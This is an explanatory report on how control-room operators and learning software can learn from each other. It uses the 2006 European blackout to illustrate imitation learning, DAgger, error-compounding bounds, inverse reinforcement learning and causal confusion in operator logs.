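# Mutual learning between operators and AI in control rooms

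## What operators do and where a learning system fits in

In a control room, a small staff supervises and steers a large technical system, such as a power grid, a chemical plant, a railway or a stretch of airspace. These staff are called operators, and in this report the term includes air traffic controllers and the dispatchers of grids and railways. Automatic equipment does most of the moment-to-moment regulating. Operators handle the rest through manual actions, which are control decisions they make and enter themselves, such as opening a valve, switching a power line or giving a pilot a new heading. Computers store many of these actions along with the state of the system at the time, and engineers can use this record, the action log, to train software that proposes similar actions or carries them out. Operators who work beside the software may learn from it in turn, and this two-way process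 is called mutual learning, or co-learning.

### An overloaded line

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and a protective relay disconnects it at a set threshold. The current then shifts to other lines and may overload some of them. A run of such failures can end in a blackout. Dispatchers therefore try to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single component, a rule called the N-1 criterion.

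Dispatchers in northern Germany faced such a line on the evening of 4 November 2006. *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, a report by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's transmission companies, gives a minute-by-minute account. A shipyard had asked the grid company E.ON Netz to switch off a double 380-kilovolt line so that a cruise ship could pass down the river Ems. Dispatchers opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39 and immediately received warnings of high flow on two other lines. At 21:41 the neighbouring company, RWE TSO, told E.ON Netz that the line joining their grids, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, had a safety limit of 1,795 amperes. In three more phone calls between 21:46 and 21:52, the companies judged the situation to be tight. The current passed the limit between 22:05 and 22:07, and at 22:08 RWE TSO rang to ask for urgent action.

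A dispatcher in that position can change how lines connect inside a substation, which reroutes the flow quickly and at little cost. Power stations can also raise or lower their output (redispatching), but that costs more money, and under E.ON Netz's contract it took at least 15 minutes to start. Today dispatchers can also limit consumption or use batteries. Another option is to wait. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a morning when the 7:00 forecast shows a possible overload at 9:00, but by 8:00 a new simulation shows that the problem has gone, so the best decision was to do nothing.

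How long a dispatcher can wait depends on the remedy. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe a "last time to decide" for each action, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If we take 22:10, when the line failed, as the deadline in the German case, the last time to decide on redispatching was 21:55 or earlier, at most three minutes after the last of the calls in which everyone agreed that the situation was tight.

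By 22:08 switching was the dispatchers' only remaining option. They decided to couple two busbars (the heavy conductors that lines connect to) at the Landesbergen substation. Judging from experience, without a load-flow calculation, they expected this to take about 80 amperes off the line. In UCTE's later simulation, it added 67 amperes. The relay at Wehrendorf tripped the line, other lines tripped after it, the European grid broke into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. UCTE did not count the coupling as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure.

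Psychologists would describe much of this as a loss of situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. The dispatchers had the warnings but apparently lacked a fact they needed to interpret them, which was that the relay at the far end of the line would trip at 2,100 amperes, while the one at their own end would trip at 3,000. E.ON Netz said that its dispatchers did not know the lower figure. RWE TSO said that it had supplied the figure years before, and it gave the settings again in one of that evening's calls. The dispatchers also misjudged what would happen next, and their error was in the more dangerous direction.

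Control room operators have little attention to spare. Marot and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE describe operators who work with dozens of screens, look for remedies by hand and test them one at a time in a simulator. The presentation *Building smarter grids with AI* reports that at the grid company E-REDES there were up to 200 alarm messages a minute, and only about a tenth of 8.6 million logged records were relevant.

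### Why people still take these decisions

Some responses that night were automatic. Relays disconnected lines, and when the frequency in western Europe fell towards 49 hertz from its normal 50, equipment cut off blocks of customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. A machine can make these responses much faster than a person because each is triggered when a single measured quantity crosses a threshold, and engineers have decided beforehand what should happen.

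The choice at Landesbergen was different because it arose from a rare combination of circumstances: a ship's passage brought forward by three hours, heavy east-west flows, and construction work at another substation that closed off one of the usual routes for the current. Operators also have to account for conditions that don't show up in sensor data. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a circuit breaker in poor condition, which dispatchers know about and seldom use. Operators' goals also conflict. They want to prevent overloads, keep wind and solar power flowing, spend little and leave colleagues with a manageable workload, and they have to weigh the chance of an event against its consequences. Someone also has to answer for the result, and Marot and colleagues doubt that anyone but a human operator can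 reasonably do so at present.

These reasons for leaving a decision to people also make it hard for a model to learn. Rare events supply few examples, and the recorded state omits unmeasured conditions. Donnot and colleagues still see an advantage in fitting a model to dispatchers' actions, because if dispatchers avoid the worn breaker, the model will too, even though nobody entered the defect in a database. That seems right while the breaker stays worn, but after a repair the model would keep avoiding it until enough new actions had accumulated.

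### The learning cycle

The cycle begins when operators act and computers record the results. RTE archives a snapshot of the French high-voltage grid every five minutes. Donnot and colleagues had about 485,000 of these snapshots, from November 2011 to August 2016, each covering more than 11,000 lines. The archive doesn't record why operators acted or waited, so a switching operation after a lightning strike looks the same as a routine breaker test, and a considered decision to wait looks the same as an hour of inactivity.

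So the researchers had to work out which changes had been remedies. They combined the grid's layout at one moment with the production and consumption of a later moment, and simulated what would have happened if nobody had switched anything in between. Where an overload appeared, they searched the changes that dispatchers had really made for one that removed it. For the first half of 2012 they computed 1,163,940 of these hypothetical grids. Of these, 81,476 were unsafe, and in 17,587 a single recorded change removed an overload. This yielded 3,266 different remedial actions, all of which would have helped, though dispatchers had not necessarily made them for that purpose. To keep the computation manageable, the team used a simplified safety test without the N-1 criterion. The method would have discarded the busbar coupling at Landesbergen because it did not relieve the line, whereas a model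 fitted to the raw log would have treated it as an example to follow.

Engineers use pairs of this kind, a stressed grid and the action that relieved it, to fit a learned policy, a rule or model that maps a state of the system to an action. They can train it to predict the operator's action directly (behavioural cloning) or try to infer the goals behind the actions (inverse reinforcement learning). Donnot and colleagues designed a system in which the model picks the substation where switching is most likely to help, a program lists the possible switching operations there, and the usual grid simulator checks them before a dispatcher sees any. Most of this was still a plan in 2017. The team had tested only a fast neural network for estimating power flows, with errors of roughly one to two per cent on two small standard grids.

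Once the software is in use, operators accept, alter or reject its proposals, and the log records their responses. Donnot and colleagues suggest retraining at weekends, or overnight if computing power allows. From the first retraining onwards, the log no longer records only what people decide by themselves.

### Shadowing, recommendation and execution

The same learned policy can be used at different points in the dispatcher's work. *Comparing Two Decision Support Modes Using the Cognitive Shadow Online Policy-Capturing System* (Lafond, Labonté and colleagues, 2020) compares a recommendation mode with a shadowing mode. In recommendation mode, the proposal is on the screen at 22:08, before the dispatcher has decided. That saves time when there are two minutes left, but the dispatcher may never make an independent assessment.

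In shadowing mode, the dispatcher chooses first. The software compares that choice with the one it predicted and displays a message only if they differ. The dispatcher can then keep or change the choice. The Cognitive Shadow, a prototype that works this way, builds its model from one person's earlier decisions and is meant to catch slips due to distraction or fatigue. *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 44 students and university employees, who chose routes for an aircraft around bad weather. Among those whose models had learned only from ordinary choices, the model matched 72% of first choices in the test phase and 86% of final ones, so people switched to the model's answer in about half of the disagreements. A designer who logs only final choices will therefore overestimate the model's accuracy.

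Shadowing can miss a mistake that operators make out of habit. If the dispatchers in the German case would usually have coupled the busbars, a model of their habits would have predicted it, and no message would have appeared. The simulator check that Donnot and colleagues insist on would have helped more that night than either way of timing the advice.

In execution mode, the software sends the switching command and the dispatcher supervises. If the process is slow, the dispatcher has time to step in. At Landesbergen, the line tripped almost immediately, too soon for anyone to reverse the command.

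Researchers grade such arrangements more finely by level of automation. Urban railways use a scale that runs from manual driving without automatic protection to trains with no staff aboard. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, apply the idea to separate stages of a task: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and implementing it. A tool may automate nearly everything up to the choice of action and leave a person to implement it. Mussi and colleagues use the term "management by consent" for arrangements in which the software acts once a person has approved. *The Concept of the Deep Learning-Based System "Artificial Dispatcher"* (2018) describes a mode in which the dispatcher performs some actions and the machine performs others.

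### Three meanings of mutual learning

Writers on the subject tend to group several ideas under one heading. *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI* (2019) defines co-learning by mutual understanding, mutual benefit and mutual growth together. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a literature review, searched for co-adaptation, co-evolution and mutual adaptation as well as co-learning. Separating these meanings helps when judging evidence.

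After another year of data, the model may propose better switching operations for overloaded lines. Testing it on cases it has not seen would show whether it has improved.

The operator's unaided skill may improve, so that the dispatcher finds better remedies when the software is down. Only a test without the software can measure this, because people can make good decisions with help without learning. In an experiment on nutrition choices by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), people who received a simulated AI recommendation with an explanation before choosing made better decisions than people without help, but they did not learn.

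The dispatcher and the model may instead merely adjust to each other. The dispatcher learns to ignore the model's proposals during construction work, when they are poor, and the model picks up the dispatcher's preference for a certain substation. *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* treats such teamwork as something that people and software have to learn in addition to the task. This adjustment can be valuable, but agreement can also rise while neither gets better at relieving overloads, for example if the dispatcher drifts towards the model's proposals and the next version learns from the resulting decisions.

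### Systems that do not learn from operators

Much of the AI that engineers are building for control rooms takes no lessons from operators' past actions. One alternative is to compute an optimum. Donnot and colleagues write the dispatcher's problem as

minimise R(ρ) + T(τ), subject to S(grid ⊙ {ρ, τ}) = ∅,

where ρ is a set of redispatching actions and τ a set of switching actions, R and T are their costs, and S lists the security problems that remain once the actions have been applied to the grid. The list has to be empty. France alone has some 3,000 generating sites, and RTE can operate more than 30,000 breakers, so the problem is very large. Someone also has to write down every cost and constraint, including the worn breaker. GridOptions, a tool already at work in a transmission control room, uses optimisation to offer operators several different plans.

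Another approach is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually learns to choose the actions that score well. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, hosts AINETUS, a project that builds such agents to relieve congested grids. These agents may find switching operations that no dispatcher would think of, but they can also exploit whatever the simulator leaves out.

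Learning from operators avoids much of the work of writing down what they know, and Donnot and colleagues expect dispatchers to accept proposals that resemble their own past work. They openly assume that dispatchers' security decisions are optimal given the information available. The coupling at Landesbergen was not optimal if the available information includes a simulation that nobody ran. A model that only imitates operators also cannot find a better remedy than those in the log, so the RTE team wanted to start with imitation and then let the model improve by trial in a simulator, as the Go program AlphaGo had done.

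In this literature, the expert in "imitation learning" is not always a person. de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained a neural network on the choices of two rule-based programs. The network ran a simulated grid only slightly worse than the programs did. This is good evidence that a network can copy a consistent rule quickly and with little computation, but little evidence about whether one can copy dispatchers, who differ from one another and know things that are not in the data.

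### What each kind of evidence can establish

Researchers can use theory to work out what follows from an assumption, such as that dispatchers' decisions are optimal, but not to find out how often the assumption holds. Tests on recorded data measure how often a model picks the same action as the operator. These tests need few resources and use real decisions, but the log records only what actually happened. Without a trustworthy simulator, researchers cannot tell whether a different action proposed by the model would have been better or worse.

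In simulator and laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to modes such as shadowing or recommendation, and so attribute differences in their decisions to the mode. But the participants are often novices, and sessions last only hours (two in the weather-avoidance study), so these experiments cannot measure loss of skill over years of service. Field data cover years of work with real stakes, but staffing, equipment and workload change over the same period, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the software. Observers in working control rooms can see whether and how operators use a tool, but they usually see only a few rooms and have no matching room without the tool for comparison.

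## Theory of inferring a strategy from recorded actions

Copying operators' recorded actions is simpler than inferring their goals, but a model that copies them makes errors when it runs a plant by itself, and these errors can lead it into situations the recordings don't cover. Inferring goals partly avoids this problem, but a single log usually fits several different sets of goals.

### Copying the actions

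Behavioural cloning treats the log as a list of worked examples. Each example pairs a state of the system, s, with the action a that the operator took in it. The engineer chooses a family of models, each of which gives a probability π(a | s) for every possible action in every state, and searches the family for the model that maximises

Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where the sum runs over all entries in the log. This is the maximum-likelihood principle: the best model is the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose dispatchers met practically the same overload ten times, changed generation seven times and switched a line three times. The sum is largest when the model gives changing generation a probability of 70%.

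Most of the work comes before fitting the model. The engineer must decide which measurements make up the state, such as line currents, planned outages and the time of day, and define the actions. A dispatcher who opens two breakers within a minute has probably made one decision rather than two, and intervals without any action also need a label. The engineer then sets aside part of the log for checking, preferably whole weeks. Snapshots five minutes apart are nearly identical, so a model checked on scattered snapshots could pass by memorizing their neighbors. A computer adjusts the model's parameters to fit the remaining entries. Finally, the engineer chooses a rule for turning the model's probabilities into a single action, usually to take the most probable one. The procedure never uses information about whether an action worked.

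### How small errors grow

When engineers check a model against reserved log entries, its errors don't affect later states. Whatever it predicts for 22:05, the next entry shows the state that followed the dispatcher's real action. In execution mode, the model's own action helps to produce the next state. In *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*, Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) describe the work of grid, railway and air traffic operators as a Markov decision process, a chain of states in which each action changes the odds of what comes next.

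Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived an upper bound on these consequences in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let T be the number of decisions in a run, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the share of decisions on which the model departs from the operator, measured in the states that the operator's own actions lead to. The model's expected total loss exceeds the operator's by at most εT². This is because the chance of at least one error in a run is no more than εT. After that error, the model may be in states that appear nowhere in the log, and in the worst case it gets every later decision wrong, adding a loss of at most T. With an error rate of 1% and 50 decisions, the chance of an error is at most 0.5 and the added loss at most 50, so the bound is 25, half of the greatest possible loss. If one error did not make later errors more likely, the expected extra loss would be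 at most εT = 0.5.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that for some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T. They also give a formula for an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. For a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes.

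Simulated robots show a similar pattern. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) cloned an expert that steered a robot through mazes. The clone reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, and 71% in one that took about 700. It reached 31% in a third task that took more than 1,000 steps, though the robot in that task also had a different body.

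In a control room, compounding error is mainly a problem in execution mode and when operators accept nearly every proposal. In recommendation and shadowing modes, the operator chooses the action that reaches the plant, so the system stays in states that operators produce, at least while they judge the proposals for themselves.

Compounding error is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the states in a model's training data and those it meets in use. Other forms have nothing to do with the model. A new wind farm can change the flows on a grid, and a different raw material can change how a reactor behaves. Katashima, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Plant Automation with Behavioral Cloning and Its Calibration*, studied the problem at the Japanese company NTT Communications in a simulation of a continuous stirred-tank reactor, a vessel into which chemicals flow, react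 and flow out again. They reproduced the trouble that cloning has in states outside the demonstrations, and then tested a remedy. To the action that the clone proposed, they added a correction from a proportional controller, which pushes harder the further a measurement is from its target:

action = clone's action + K × (target − measurement).

This correction is a sensible safeguard where a target exists, such as a reactor temperature, because it does not depend on the log covering the current state. It has no obvious counterpart for switching decisions on a grid, where an action is a choice from a list and cannot be adjusted by degree. The correction also counteracts the clone's error without removing it.

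When actions are continuous, as with valve positions, an imitator's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved this in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, even for a stable system, where disturbances die away quickly, and an expert who follows a smooth, fixed rule. Their proof uses two systems that look the same in the available data. A reaction that steadies one destabilises the other, and a learner that tries to match the expert closely will sometimes pick the wrong reaction. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control did better over long runs than every learned policy.

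They built that system to be hard, so the result shows what can happen rather than what usually does. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain cloning works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states, and that committing to short sequences of actions helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes up both ideas. A wide range of states is hard to get from a process plant's logs, because skilled operators keep the temperature close to its target. The better they are, the fewer examples their log contains of bringing it back from far away. Engineers would probably have to collect that part of the data on a simulator.

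### Asking operators about states the model reaches

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects exactly the examples that an ordinary log lacks. On a grid it might work like this:

1. Dispatchers handle a number of overloads on a simulator, and an engineer fits a first model to their actions.
2. The model runs the simulated grid, mistakes included, and the computer stores every state that it gets into.
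3. Dispatchers look at those states and enter what they would have done in each.
4. The engineer adds their answers to the earlier examples and fits a new model to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineer keeps the model that performs best in validation.

In the early rounds, the expert can make some of the decisions in step 2, so that a poor first model does not spend time in states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game, where it learned from a human player, and in *Super Mario Bros.*, where it learned from a planning program.

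Leaving aside a constant, the method guarantees that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the successive models reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 50 decisions, an error rate of 1% and u = 1, the bound is 0.5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u is 50 and the bound is 25 again.

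So the method's guarantee is strongest where people can recover from mistakes, as when an operator has an hour to correct a drifting temperature. It is weaker for cases like Landesbergen, where the dispatchers had no time to reverse the coupling. DAgger also takes up operators' time, and the number of rounds in the guarantee grows with uT. Operators' answers may also differ from their real decisions, because a dispatcher who looks at a stored state has no colleague on the telephone and no consequences to fear.

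A log from recommendation or shadowing mode shows where operators disagree with the model, but it does not serve the same purpose, because the disagreements occur in states that operators have produced and the model has already influenced some of the decisions.

### A less pessimistic bound

For more than a decade, the εT² bound was a standard argument for preferring methods like DAgger to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this argument was too pessimistic, at least under certain conditions.

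The figure of 25 comes from knowing only that 1% of decisions are wrong, which allows the errors to be scattered so that half of all runs contain one. If the errors instead all occur in one run out of a hundred, which goes wrong from the start, the extra cost is at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The bound therefore depends on the share of runs that contain any disagreement, and Foster and colleagues proved that fitting by maximum likelihood keeps this share low. The share is the same whether the model or the operator is in control, because both would take the same actions and meet the same states until the first disagreement.

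Their guarantee for n recorded runs is

extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible cost of a run, N is the number of candidate rules in the family and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. If each decision can cost up to 1, doubling the length of a run doubles the number of runs that the engineer needs, whereas under the older analysis it quadruples. The numbers are still large. For runs of 50 decisions, a thousand candidate rules and a 5% chance of failure, the bound falls to 0.5 only after about 8,500 runs. Real models may need far fewer, because this is an upper limit, but no power company has a log of 8,500 serious overloads that dispatchers handled in 50 steps each.

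The conditions are a bigger obstacle than the numbers. The expert must always act the same way in the same state, the family of models must contain the expert's rule, and a single rule must apply throughout the run. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not make imitation noticeably worse. But their experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same design, so the family contained the expert's rule. When the task was to close brackets in the correct order, longer sequences did make imitation harder, because the rule became more complex.

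Dispatchers meet none of these conditions fully. They differ from one another, and the same dispatcher may choose differently on two similar evenings. When the expert's choices vary at random, the bound on how much worse the model performs than the expert shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as much data. If dispatchers rely on something the model cannot see, there may be no model in the family that can reproduce what they do. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow again with the length of the run, for example when the expert uses the whole history but the model sees only the present state. One statistical method avoids this growth but requires too much computation to be practical, and they proved that no method that fits the model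 one decision at a time can avoid it.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their ideal conditions, questioning the expert cannot improve on cloning in general. It can still help in particular cases, such as when the expert's first move is hard to imitate but a bad move is easy to correct. Grid operation may well be such a case. A dispatcher's first remedy can depend on many things, but reversing a switch that has just raised the current on an overloaded line is a simple rule, if there is time. A log of competent work contains few examples of such reversals, and DAgger would produce them.

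### Inferring the goals behind the actions

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that operators weigh several considerations when they choose an action. It looks for the weights that would explain their recorded choices, and a program can then use those weights to plan in situations that the log does not cover.

People don't always pick the option that is best by their own standards, so researchers commonly assume that better options are merely more likely. In the logistic choice model, which Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use in a more general form, the probability of an action a is

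P(a) = exp(−β × C(a)) / Σ exp(−β × C(a′)),

where C(a) is the weighted total of everything the operator dislikes about the action, and the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β measures consistency. At β = 0 the operator chooses at random, and as β grows the operator almost always takes the option with the lowest total.

Imagine an overload with two remedies. Switching has a cost of 1 and a risk of 3. Changing generation has a cost of 4 and a risk of 1. If w_c is the weight that the operator puts on cost and w_r the weight on risk, the totals are w_c + 3w_r for switching and 4w_c + w_r for changing generation. The log-odds of changing generation, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of switching, are therefore

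β(2w_r − 3w_c).

Suppose the log shows dispatchers changing generation in 73% of such cases, or log-odds of 1. Only relative weights matter, so we can set w_c = 1. A dispatcher with w_r = 2 and β = 1 fits the figure exactly, since 1 × (4 − 3) = 1. So does a dispatcher with w_r = 3 and β = 1/3, since (6 − 3)/3 = 1. The second dispatcher cares more about risk but acts on it less consistently. Any w_r above 1.5 fits with a matching β. A longer log of the same situation would estimate the 73% more precisely but would not separate the dispatcher's priorities from their consistency.

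The difference matters once conditions change. If better equipment reduces switching's risk from 3 to 2, the log-odds become β(w_r − 3w_c). The model with w_r = 2 then predicts that dispatchers will change generation in 27% of cases, and the model with w_r = 3 predicts 50%. A planning program that uses the weights directly would choose switching with w_r = 2 and rate the two actions equally with w_r = 3.

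### How far other situations and other people help

The engineer can solve for both unknowns if the log also covers the situation with the safer switch, by checking whether the rate there is 27% or 50%. This works only if the dispatcher's weights and consistency are the same in both situations. A dispatcher who has an hour to think in one and two minutes in the other may have the same priorities but a very different β in each.

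Sequences of decisions add a second kind of ambiguity. A dispatcher might change generation because it is the better choice now, or because it leaves the grid in a better position for the evening peak. Cao and colleagues proved that even if the engineer knows β and has a perfect record of how the expert acts in one environment, the expert's goals still have as many undetermined values as there are states. The engineer can identify the goals up to a constant by observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to several experts who share a goal and work in different environments. Two substations with different layouts might meet these conditions if their dispatchers have the same goals.

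Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use people of differing skill instead. Their method needs one expert whose choices are optimal and others known to fall short by no more than a given amount. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists the work among the results of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic.

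If a senior dispatcher in the original example always changes generation, and this is optimal, then 2w_r − 3w_c cannot be negative, and w_r is at least 1.5. If a junior dispatcher always switches, and the junior's choices are at most 1 unit worse than the senior's, then 2w_r − 3w_c is at most 1, and w_r lies between 1.5 and 2. If we know only that the junior is at most 10 units worse, w_r could be as high as 6.5, and we have learned little. A junior who always does the same as the senior would add no information. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in general, extra experts narrow the range when they act differently from the best expert and are nearly as good. Learning from them also requires more data, especially if they choose at random among several options.

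A control room would probably struggle to get the figure for how much worse the junior is. Measuring it in units of overall cost requires already knowing how to weigh cost against risk, which is what the method is supposed to find out. Instructors' scores from simulator training could provide a rough limit, but the inferred goals would then partly be the instructors' own.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make a more fundamental objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They separate a person's goals from the planner that turns those goals into actions, and prove that any goals fit any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. For example, a dispatcher might like cost and risk, with weights of −1 and −2, but tend to choose the less attractive option, with β = −1. This dispatcher changes generation in 73% of the original cases and in 27% of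 those with the safer switch, just like the sensible dispatcher with w_r = 2 and β = 1. Observing them in more situations wouldn't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations of this kind can be as simple as the reasonable one.

The engineer therefore has to assume something about how people choose. The engineer can reasonably assume that control-room dispatchers dislike overloads, because they are trained and required to avoid them, but the assumption that they err only at random is much harder to defend. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that false beliefs and other systematic errors mislead methods designed for random noise. The dispatchers at Landesbergen, for example, wrongly expected the coupling to reduce the current on the line. An algorithm that calculated the consequences with a correct simulator, and assumed the dispatchers knew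 them, would treat the coupling as evidence that they did not much mind a higher current.

### What the log leaves out

Logs don't record much of what prompts an operator to act. RWE TSO's phone call at 22:08 was the immediate prompt for the coupling, but a file of currents and breaker positions would show only a line over its limit for a few minutes, then a switching operation. A model fitted to that file will attribute the timing to whatever else changed around 22:08.

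In the maze experiments by Tagor and colleagues, the expert knew which way the robot was facing. The imitator had only a compass, and a wind it could not observe disturbed the reading. In the training data, the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns, so ordinary methods relied on it. When the wind changed, they steered the robot into walls and almost never reached the goal. Methods that ignored the compass and used only the readings that influenced the expert did much better, and the two new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. To choose the right readings, however, the engineer needs a diagram of what influences what, and drawing one for a control room still requires finding out about the phone calls. The new methods also learned from trials in the simulated environment, not only from a log.

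Some information reaches the log only after the operator has acted. Operators of a chemical plant, for example, may send a sample to the laboratory and act before the result comes back. If the database files the result under the time of sampling, the model's data will include something the operator did not know. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with such delayed measurements. It distinguishes predicting the action that accompanied a recorded state from predicting how the expert would act if someone changed the state and left everything else alone. A model that controls a plant has to do the second, and a good fit to the log does not guarantee that it can.

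Deliberate inaction is also hard to infer from recorded actions. Suppose that operators act in 1% of five-minute intervals. A model that always predicts "do nothing" would be right 99% of the time but useless. If the engineer removes the intervals without actions, the model is trained only on intervals in which somebody acted and can never recommend waiting. A better log would mark the intervals in which an operator considered acting and decided against it. Operators would have to record these decisions themselves, with a short reason, which is hardest when they are busiest.

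Emergencies are rare, which limits every method of inferring a strategy from recorded actions. If a certain kind of disturbance happens once in ten years on average, a five-year log has about a 60% chance of containing no example of it. A model trained on such a log will still propose an action when the disturbance comes, but it will be extrapolating from ordinary days. An average error rate can hide this problem, because a model that is wrong in only 1% of cases may be wrong in every emergency.

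### Mistaking a symptom for a cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a self-driving car that learns from video of a human driver. If the picture includes the dashboard, the model can see a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is an excellent predictor of braking, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. On the road this is disastrous, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the real hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of both the braking and the light.

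Control room data contain many fields that reflect a decision the operator has already made. For example, a dispatcher who decides to change generation may first ring the power station, and a clerk may then enter the request as "pending". A model that receives this field will predict redispatching very accurately. If the model runs by itself, however, it will not redispatch, because nobody will have made the request that it relies on.

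The error is hard to catch because it improves the usual test results. de Haan and colleagues added an indicator of the previous action to the screen of the video game *Pong*. The model that could see it predicted the expert's moves in reserved recordings better than a model that could not, and played worse. They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic driving game, in which one model received the car's recent path and the other did not:

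| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on reserved data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted better and drove about half as far, with nearly twice as many collisions.

The previous action is the most common symptom of this kind. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat" for a model that has learned to repeat it. On a grid that changes little from one snapshot to the next, "the same as five minutes ago" is nearly always a good prediction, but it fails when a decision is due. A model with history may become a copycat, but one without it cannot represent an operator who remembers what happened an hour ago, which brings back the growing errors that Rohatgi and colleagues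 describe.

More recordings of the same kind won't solve the problem, because the symptom still predicts the action in all of them. Someone has to break the link between the two. de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of the inputs, looked for states in which different subsets led to different actions, and asked the expert about those states. They needed far fewer questions than DAgger. In a control room, an engineer could show dispatchers the same overload with the "pending" field on and off, and ask what they would do in each case. Where questions were impractical, de Haan and colleagues let the candidate policies act and kept the subset whose policy scored best, which for a grid would require a simulator.

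The problem is still open. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and says that each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive questioning of the expert.

### Averaging two sound strategies

A thunderstorm lies straight ahead of an aircraft. In this situation, one air traffic controller usually turns aircraft 30 degrees to the left and another turns them 30 degrees to the right. Both turns are safe. An engineer pools their logs and fits a model that predicts the heading change by minimising the squared error. The best prediction is then the average of −30 and +30, which is zero, so the model directs the aircraft into the storm.

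A model that gives a probability to each possible turn avoids this. It assigns 50% to left and 50% to right, and either choice is sound. But it can still fail over several steps. If the model chooses independently at each decision, it may turn the aircraft left and, two minutes later, right, back towards the storm. On a grid, one dispatcher may open breaker A and then close coupler B, while a colleague prefers C and then D. A model that doesn't track which plan it has started can open A and close D, a combination that neither dispatcher would use and that nobody has checked.

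Robotics researchers face the same problem, and Simchowitz and colleagues mention that it is the usual reason for using models that can represent several strategies at once. Predicting a whole sequence of actions also helps, because it commits the model to one plan. Another solution is to fit a separate model to each operator, as the Cognitive Shadow does. This preserves each person's strategy but divides an already small set of examples among many models.

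Mixed strategies also make goals harder to infer. If dispatchers who always change generation work 73% of the relevant shifts, and dispatchers who always switch work the other 27%, the pooled log shows the same 73% as before. The logistic model would represent them all as a single, rather inconsistent dispatcher, even though each of them is perfectly consistent.

### When a model can outperform the people it copies

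A perfect clone of an operator performs exactly as well as the operator and makes the same mistakes. Foster and colleagues state their guarantees relative to the expert and do not assume that the expert is optimal, so a small error by this measure means only that the model is not much worse than the expert.

A clone can outperform the operators it copies if their mistakes are random and the model leaves them out. Suppose that changing generation is the right answer, and that dispatchers choose it 73% of the time and mistakenly choose switching, at random, the other 27%. A model that always takes the most probable action will be right every time. Psychologists call this effect judgmental bootstrapping. It requires that, in each kind of situation, operators choose the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If switching is actually the right answer, dispatchers are right 27%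 of the time and the model never is.

Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning goals to copying behaviour when a system has to outperform people or work in new surroundings. Once a program has inferred the weights operators give to cost and risk, it can search in a simulator for actions better than any in the log. The result depends on the weights as well as the simulator, because a thorough search will also find actions that look good only because the weights are wrong.
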